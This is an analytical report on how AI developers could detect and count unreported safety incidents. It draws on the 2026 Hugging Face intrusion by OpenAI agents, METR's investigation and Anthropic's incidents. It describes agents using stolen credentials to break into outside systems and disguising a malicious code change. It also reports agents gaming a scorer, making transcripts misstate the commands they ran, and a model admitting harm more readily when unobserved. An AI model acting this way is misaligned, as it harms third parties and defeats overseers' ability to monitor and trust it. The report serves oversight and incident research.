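Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own records before it knew whose AI was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the break-in. Hugging Face then had AI agents read the attacker's full log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct the timeline, which took hours instead of the usual days.

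Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines. A developer that reviews logs of dangerous behaviour would need a reviewer model without such filters, or it might get no verdict on the most important transcripts.

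Fortune (2026) reports that the attack ran from July 9 to July 13 and involved 17,600 actions. Hugging Face says most of them failed, so the size of the log is a poor measure of harm, but it does show how much evidence one incident can leave for a reviewer.

Hugging Face's early account of the damage, on July 16, was incomplete. It described an attacker who had run code on one of the workers that process its datasets and had then moved into several internal clusters. Six weeks later OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face's help, reported that agents had run code on 41 of those workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The companies could tell they were investigating the same intrusion because their records shared credentials, the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account where the agents kept files. Matching events across two lists would be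 much harder without such identifiers.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders read its records. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

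OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests, but METR's analysis covers only those that used the message board. In two-stage review terms, METR read only flagged records. It can therefore describe how agents behaved once they had found the board, but not how many others reached the internet or attacked something by themselves. METR also notes that its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, some of it on other message boards. OpenAI selected the records, and supplied a fuller set for the third visit after METR pointed out gaps.

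Three people could not read that much, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". METR's classifier was poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories. The investigators also mistook "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

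The most worrying finding for anyone who relies on transcripts is that they can misstate what an agent did. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had succeeded in running a different command from the one they appeared to run. These cases were all minor, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are compatible only if METR and OpenAI mean different records or count different things as tampering. Either way, reviewers of agent transcripts face a risk that hospital reviewers seldom have to consider, that the subject has altered the record, so they should check important commands against a network or system log that the agent could not edit.

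The investigators and OpenAI broadly agree on what the agents did but not on why they did it. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to find solutions to their tasks online. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but thought the scorer might reject those answers. Hospital reviewers also agree less when they have to make inferences.

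METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. METR admits that while drafting, it was aware the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions, but the tone may be gentler as a result. The investigation's scope did not include checking OpenAI's own account.

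METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader in that it gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could look for events that Anthropic's searches missed. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend.

### Rates that depend on the denominator

That summer, the UK AI Security Institute found incidents in ten of 122 runs, or 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent. Anthropic's first search found incidents in 0.004 percent of runs, a rate almost 2,000 times lower.

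Differences between the two reviews could help explain the gap, so it doesn't mean that the Institute's tests were 2,000 times more dangerous or its staff that much better at finding harm. Anthropic points out that the Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. The Institute's 122 runs were all attempts at one challenge, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs came from a mixture of tests, and most of Anthropic's runs may have given the model little reason to leave its environment. The two reviews may also have used different thresholds for counting an event.

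Anthropic got a much higher figure when it simulated the circumstances of its incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of those runs. However, an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. None of these percentages measures how often an AI system causes harm at work, because none comes from a sample of ordinary work.

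People outside the companies can search only what has become public. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases that people submit, mostly from news reports. Other researchers search social media for users' complaints. Both methods can find real events that a developer has missed, but neither can give a rate, because nobody outside knows how many runs took place or what share of the bad ones anyone reported. Hospital incident reports also miss an unknown share of events, but hospitals know how many patients they treated.

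The four Anthropic incidents show that a count of public cases can mislead. No public database could have listed any of them before July 30, though the earliest was six months old by then, and all four were public by September 10. A chart of AI incidents by publication date would have risen that summer because Anthropic had searched its logs and published the results. A developer that did neither would have added nothing to the chart and looked safer.

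Public collections also miss certain kinds of event almost entirely. A customer whose database disappears may complain online, but a sealed test has no customer, and the companies that Anthropic's models attacked did not know about the attacks. It is also unclear what counts as one event. The Hugging Face intrusion could be one entry or 700, one for each agent that took part.

These collections are better as a source of triggers. Each public case describes something a developer can look for in its own records. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published such a case.

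## Whether trigger sampling could estimate unreported AI safety events

Developers learned from their searches in 2026 which severe incidents they had overlooked, but not what share of all their safety events normally reaches the incident register. To estimate that share, a developer could follow the HHS Office of Inspector General in finding events in the records before checking whether anyone had reported them. A few thousand record reviews would probably be enough for common, mild events, but no practical sample would be large enough for rare, severe ones.

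### A study on the inspectors' pattern

The study starts with a written definition of the event, because reviewers who define it after opening the records will tend to fit the definition to what they find. "An agent exceeded its permissions" is too vague, because a user may allow something that the developer's policy forbids, and the owner of an outside system may object to both. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of 18 AI incidents, deals with this by naming the source of each broken rule and the people who hold the agent to it. A workable definition might be that an agent took an action that its user or the developer's written policy did not allow, and the action took effect. Reviewers can check this against tool calls and system logs without deciding what the agent intended.

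Staff then list every run in the chosen period and give a reason for each exclusion. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, has outsiders rederive the exclusions from the stated population. Another check starts from a different record. At OpenAI, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although gaps within the transcripts reduced its coverage of their activity to a little over 90 percent. A developer could do the same with random connections from its network log. With this check, Anthropic might have found the set of transcripts it first missed.

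Somebody also has to copy the register on a fixed date, so that people who hear about the study can't improve the result by filing late reports. The date affects the result. In one incident Bouke lists, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI detected it on August 11. A copy made 30 days after the run would have lacked the event, but one made after 60 days could have included it.

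A computer screens the whole list for triggers, such as large deletions and refused permissions. Someone who does not work with the teams under review draws random samples of flagged and unflagged runs. Two reviewers read each sampled run separately, and a senior reviewer settles their disagreements. None of the reviewers can see the register, because a reviewer who knows that staff reported a run is more likely to find an event in it, which would make the register look more complete than it is.

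Models can help prepare the transcripts, but people should make the decisions. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with an innocuous description, to a private Hugging Face repository. The reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

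Staff match each confirmed event to the copied register by run number, time and affected system. They separately record whether anyone had written about the event elsewhere, such as in a team's chat channel. This avoids a problem in the HHS studies, where a change in wording made it hard to tell whether staff were reporting more or hospitals were searching more.

Finally, someone asks the people responsible for each missing event why it is not in the register. They may not have noticed it, thought it was normal behaviour for an agent, told only a colleague, or dismissed an alert from a monitor. Hospital administrators had to guess at other people's reasons about two years later, but a developer could, within a few months, ask the engineer who started the run.

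The study would estimate the share of defined events in the listed runs that were in the register on the chosen date. An estimate for employees' coding agents in September would not apply to customers' agents, and it would be a weak guide to December if the company had released a new model in between. It also would not measure how safe the developer was, because a company that recorded two of its ten events may be much safer than one that recorded 800 of its 1,000.

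### Common, mild events

Suppose a developer's employees start 200,000 agent runs in a month, and reviewers look for runs in which an agent exceeded its permissions. A screen flags 10,000 runs. These numbers are invented, but an event rate of about 1 percent is plausible, since Anthropic's graders flagged milder rule-dodging in 1.7 to 4.1 percent of training episodes.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
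|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |
| Runs read | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Events found | 150 | 9 | 159 |
| Estimated events | 1,500 | 570 | 2,070 |

Allowing for chance, the true total is probably between 1,700 and 2,600. If the register holds 400 of these events, the capture rate is 19 percent, with a range of about 15 to 24 percent. The developer would know that staff report only a small minority of them, and would have 159 real cases to ask about. At 20 minutes a reading, two reviewers would need about 2,700 hours in total, or 16 months of one person's working time.

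Better sampling could reduce the review work. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) tested a method that draws more heavily from records where mistakes are likely, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. On a commercial system that was wrong less than 0.5 percent of the time, reading 500 records chosen this way gave about as precise an estimate as reading 3,000 random ones. A developer could sample unflagged runs in a similar way, using a model's suspicion score for each run, as long as every run had some chance of being selected.

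Having a model judge all 200,000 runs and then correcting the total for the model's measured error rates works badly when events are uncommon. If a million runs contain 1,000 events, a model that catches 90 percent of the events and correctly clears 99 percent of the other runs will flag 10,890 runs, of which 9,990 are false alarms. The correction recovers the right total only if the developer knows the 99 percent exactly. If tests had put that figure at 98.9 percent, the corrected total would be below zero.

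*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police reports of car crashes. It warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when about one record in a thousand contains an event. The researchers applied the correction only to records that an earlier screen had picked out, 78 percent of which were true cases. For AI events, too, a model is more useful for deciding which runs people read than for producing the count.

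The design also gives less precise estimates as events become rarer. If only one run in a thousand contained an event, the same 4,000 readings would find about 15 events among the flagged runs and one among the unflagged. With 40 events in the register, the capture rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 33 percent.

### Rare, severe events

Anthropic found seven runs with a severe incident among roughly 481 million transcripts. A random sample would need about 167 million transcripts, more than a third of the total, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The rule of three gives 206 million because it ignores that the sample would be a large share of the collection. A sample of 167 million would have only about a 1 in 29 chance of including a run from each of the four incidents. A developer that could have a model read 167 million transcripts might as well have it screen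 them all.

Anthropic did this, and it was the right way to find victims, but it is a poor way to estimate what share of severe events the company misses, because nobody knows how many the screen overlooked or the reviewing model wrongly cleared. The count also depends on how severe the company thinks an event must be to include it. In September, Anthropic reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another kind of event, which Anthropic disclosed the next month. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Either Anthropic considered these runs less severe than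 the four incidents, or they were not in the collection it had searched.

Even a perfect search would find too few events for a useful estimate of the capture rate. Estimating a rate of around 15 percent to within ten percentage points takes about 50 independent events. At four incidents per 481 million transcripts, a developer would have to search about 6 billion transcripts to find that many. Rare problems are also hard to measure by sampling in internet security. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) compared estimates from repeated samples of web domains with the true number of domains affected by each kind of fault. Random samples quickly gave accurate estimates for common faults, but estimating faults that affected only a few hundred domains took far more data.

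The capture rate for mild events may not hold for severe ones. In the HHS study, hospitals captured serious and temporary harm at about the same rate, but an AI developer has no such comparison. Severe events may be more visible because they do damage, or less visible because the damage happens on someone else's computers, as it did in Anthropic's incidents. Pooling public cases from many companies would not help, because someone has already noticed and disclosed every one of them.

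The most practical substitute is to stage incidents. Staff could run a mock break-out on an isolated copy of the company's systems, without warning the people on duty, and see whether it is recorded in the register. Twenty such tests would measure the company's response only to the kinds of incident that somebody thought to stage, which is less informative than a capture rate but much better than having no measurement.

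### Events that leave no record

Reviewers cannot find an event in an unlogged run. This gap in the records may be larger for AI agents than for patients, because an agent often writes its own record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, and that an agent under some form of control often records its own approvals. The paper recommends checking a log's coverage against a record that the agent does not write.

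A developer could take 200 random entries from its network logs, cloud bills and storage records and look for the transcript of the run behind each. If eight have none, the study misses about 4 percent of that activity, and the developer should publish this figure beside the capture rate. Unlogged events probably make the capture rate look too high, since staff find it hard to report what they can't reconstruct. This isn't certain, because people found out about an unlogged run in which an agent deleted other people's jobs on Anthropic's cluster.

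*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record agents' inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and that organisations deploying the agents protect the logs and make tampering evident. Such records would make later studies more complete, but they can't recover old runs.

### Disagreement over what counts

Reviewers will disagree about AI events, as they do about patient harm. Wang and colleagues compared a second set of labels for 72 published incidents with their own. The two sets agreed on the root cause of 55 incidents (kappa 0.70), which would be fairly good agreement in a hospital study. But somebody had already investigated or at least written up these incidents, and a reviewer with a raw transcript has a harder job. Published accounts can also be wrong. One headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a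 Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed it to human error.

Staff probably report doubtful events less often than clear ones, so a broad definition will produce a lower capture rate than a narrow one, as the HHS figures suggest. If staff reported both kinds equally often, disagreement between reviewers would change the total but hardly affect the capture rate. A developer can publish two rates, one for events that both reviewers accepted independently and one for all events that the senior reviewer confirmed.

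Reviewers should also avoid questions about motive where they can. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and it is much easier to check which systems a model entered.

### One mistake, many events

A single faulty setting can produce dozens of events, which raises the same counting problem as the 1,200 agents on one message board. It also complicates matching reports to events. If staff had filed one report covering all 20 visa applications and reviewers matched it to only one, the capture rate would be 5 percent.

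Lemieux and Abouzeid use separate terms for a single run, for one departure from a rule by an agent or a coordinated group, and for a set of departures that share an organisation, an environment and a chronology. A developer could calculate the capture rate once by run and once by cause. Spreading the readings over many teams and tasks would also help, because four thousand readings from one misconfigured test would mostly measure whether staff had noticed one mistake.

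This objection is harder to answer for severe events, because Anthropic's four incidents all came from one outside company's tests and may provide little more evidence than a single incident would.

### Blocked attempts

The Global Trigger Tool excludes errors that harm nobody, but an AI developer also needs to count blocked attempts. An agent can repeat a forbidden action thousands of times, and a barrier that stops it now may fail later. Bouke cites one study in which an agent attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and succeeded in 41 percent, and another in which an agent attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Counting only successes would make the second agent look far safer, although it tried at least as often.

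Incident reports seldom record how many attempts were blocked, because people write them after an attempt has succeeded. None of the 22 reports that Bouke examined gave this number. Reviewers should list blocked attempts separately from events. Few developers expect staff to file a report each time a barrier works, so counting blocked attempts as events would lower the capture rate.

### Agents and staff who adapt

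Models may behave differently when they think somebody is watching. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Retrospective sampling avoids part of this problem, because an agent can't predict months in advance which runs reviewers will read. But an agent that expects someone to read every transcript may hide things in all of them. Bouke treats concealment as missing data that makes the measured rates of both attempted and successful break-outs too low.

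Developers could make this worse by training models to avoid whatever the reviewers find. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer can still fix the faulty task or permission that caused an event, but it should not use the reviewers' judgements of visible reasoning in training.

Staff can also adapt to the triggers. If a company ranks teams by their event rates, an engineer who stops a dangerous run may record a typing error as the reason, or move awkward work to a machine with fewer logs. The unflagged sample offers some protection, because events that no longer set off triggers should start to appear there and lower the screen's measured sensitivity. Reviewers could also change a few triggers each round without announcing the changes, and keep the rest fixed so that rounds can be compared.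 These measures don't help if the work disappears from the logs altogether, so it is safer not to rank the teams.

### Reasons not to look

A developer that searches for unreported events will create documents that lawyers, regulators and journalists would want. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the company published its findings on the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The HHS inspectors thought that similar concerns about liability might have led some hospitals to withhold reports.

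This may be the strongest practical objection, because a company can avoid the risk by not doing the study. Some developers have accepted that risk. Anthropic, for example, published its incidents and encouraged other AI labs to carry out similar reviews. But it was responding to a competitor's disclosure, and a routine count of ordinary failures is less urgent and could still embarrass the company.

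A 2005 law gives US hospitals a partial solution by letting them send reports of harm to Patient Safety Organizations, which analyse them in aggregate and keep them confidential. A similar body could receive the reviewers' files and publish only the definition, the sample sizes, the rates and the reasons for missed reports. Confidentiality would need an exception, because if reviewers discover that an agent broke into another company's systems, the developer has to warn that company at once, even if the study isn't over. The warning wouldn't affect the capture rate, because staff would already have copied the register.

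### Who should do the review

| Reviewer | Access to records | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Best, including confidential logs and staff | Weak, since managers control pay and careers |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Moderate, but they need to be invited back |
| Regulator | Potentially full, if the law grants it | Strongest, though it may lack staff and technical skill |

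Internal auditors could start soonest, but few developers seem to have given them this role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit almost entirely absent from developers' published safety frameworks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because it placed its framework under the company's independent internal audit. Anthropic received 25 percent because it described internal compliance reviews but no internal audit function.

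Outside evaluators have more freedom to publish bad news, within limits. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions but not whether the agents' behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents, which is close to the question a sampling study would address. The investigators could request datasets but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but a company hired to advise a developer is not in a strong position to contradict it.

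For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them could veto the report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR acknowledges that it needed good relations with the companies and that this influenced which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Letting companies withdraw silently would be a serious flaw in a study of unreported events, because those with the lowest capture rates would have the most reason to leave.

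A regulator could review records without a company's invitation. In their first study, the HHS inspectors received answers about nearly every event, and the hospitals could not choose which patients the inspectors asked about. But a regulator would need people who can read agent transcripts, and companies might log less if they expected an official to read the logs.

The work would probably be best divided among three parties. The developer's own staff understand the logs, so they could list the runs and operate the screen. Outside reviewers would draw the samples, judge the events and keep the copy of the register. A regulator would guarantee the reviewers' access, set a common definition and reread a small share of the runs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* suggests publishing who pays, hosts and can instruct each party, and having a named person sign the conclusion,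 which seems sensible whoever judges the events.

### What current rules ask for

Existing rules mostly concern events a company already knows about. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that these rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

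The US government moved towards faster disclosure in October 2026. Hoefer reports that a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The full title of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Congress has not passed, mentions independent evaluation and reporting. Faster disclosure is useful, but it does not reveal events that the company has not noticed.

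The records for trigger sampling would come from other requirements. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to allow automatic logging over the system's lifetime, but it does not require anyone to sample the logs.

The closest proposal to a trigger study appears to be in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which lists random sampling of logs among the checks for systems that auditors have not assessed. As described, such sampling could reveal problems in those systems, but to estimate how many events go unreported, the auditors would also have to ask for the incident register and check their findings against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that developers often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods, so a reader might never learn how many logs the auditors had sampled.
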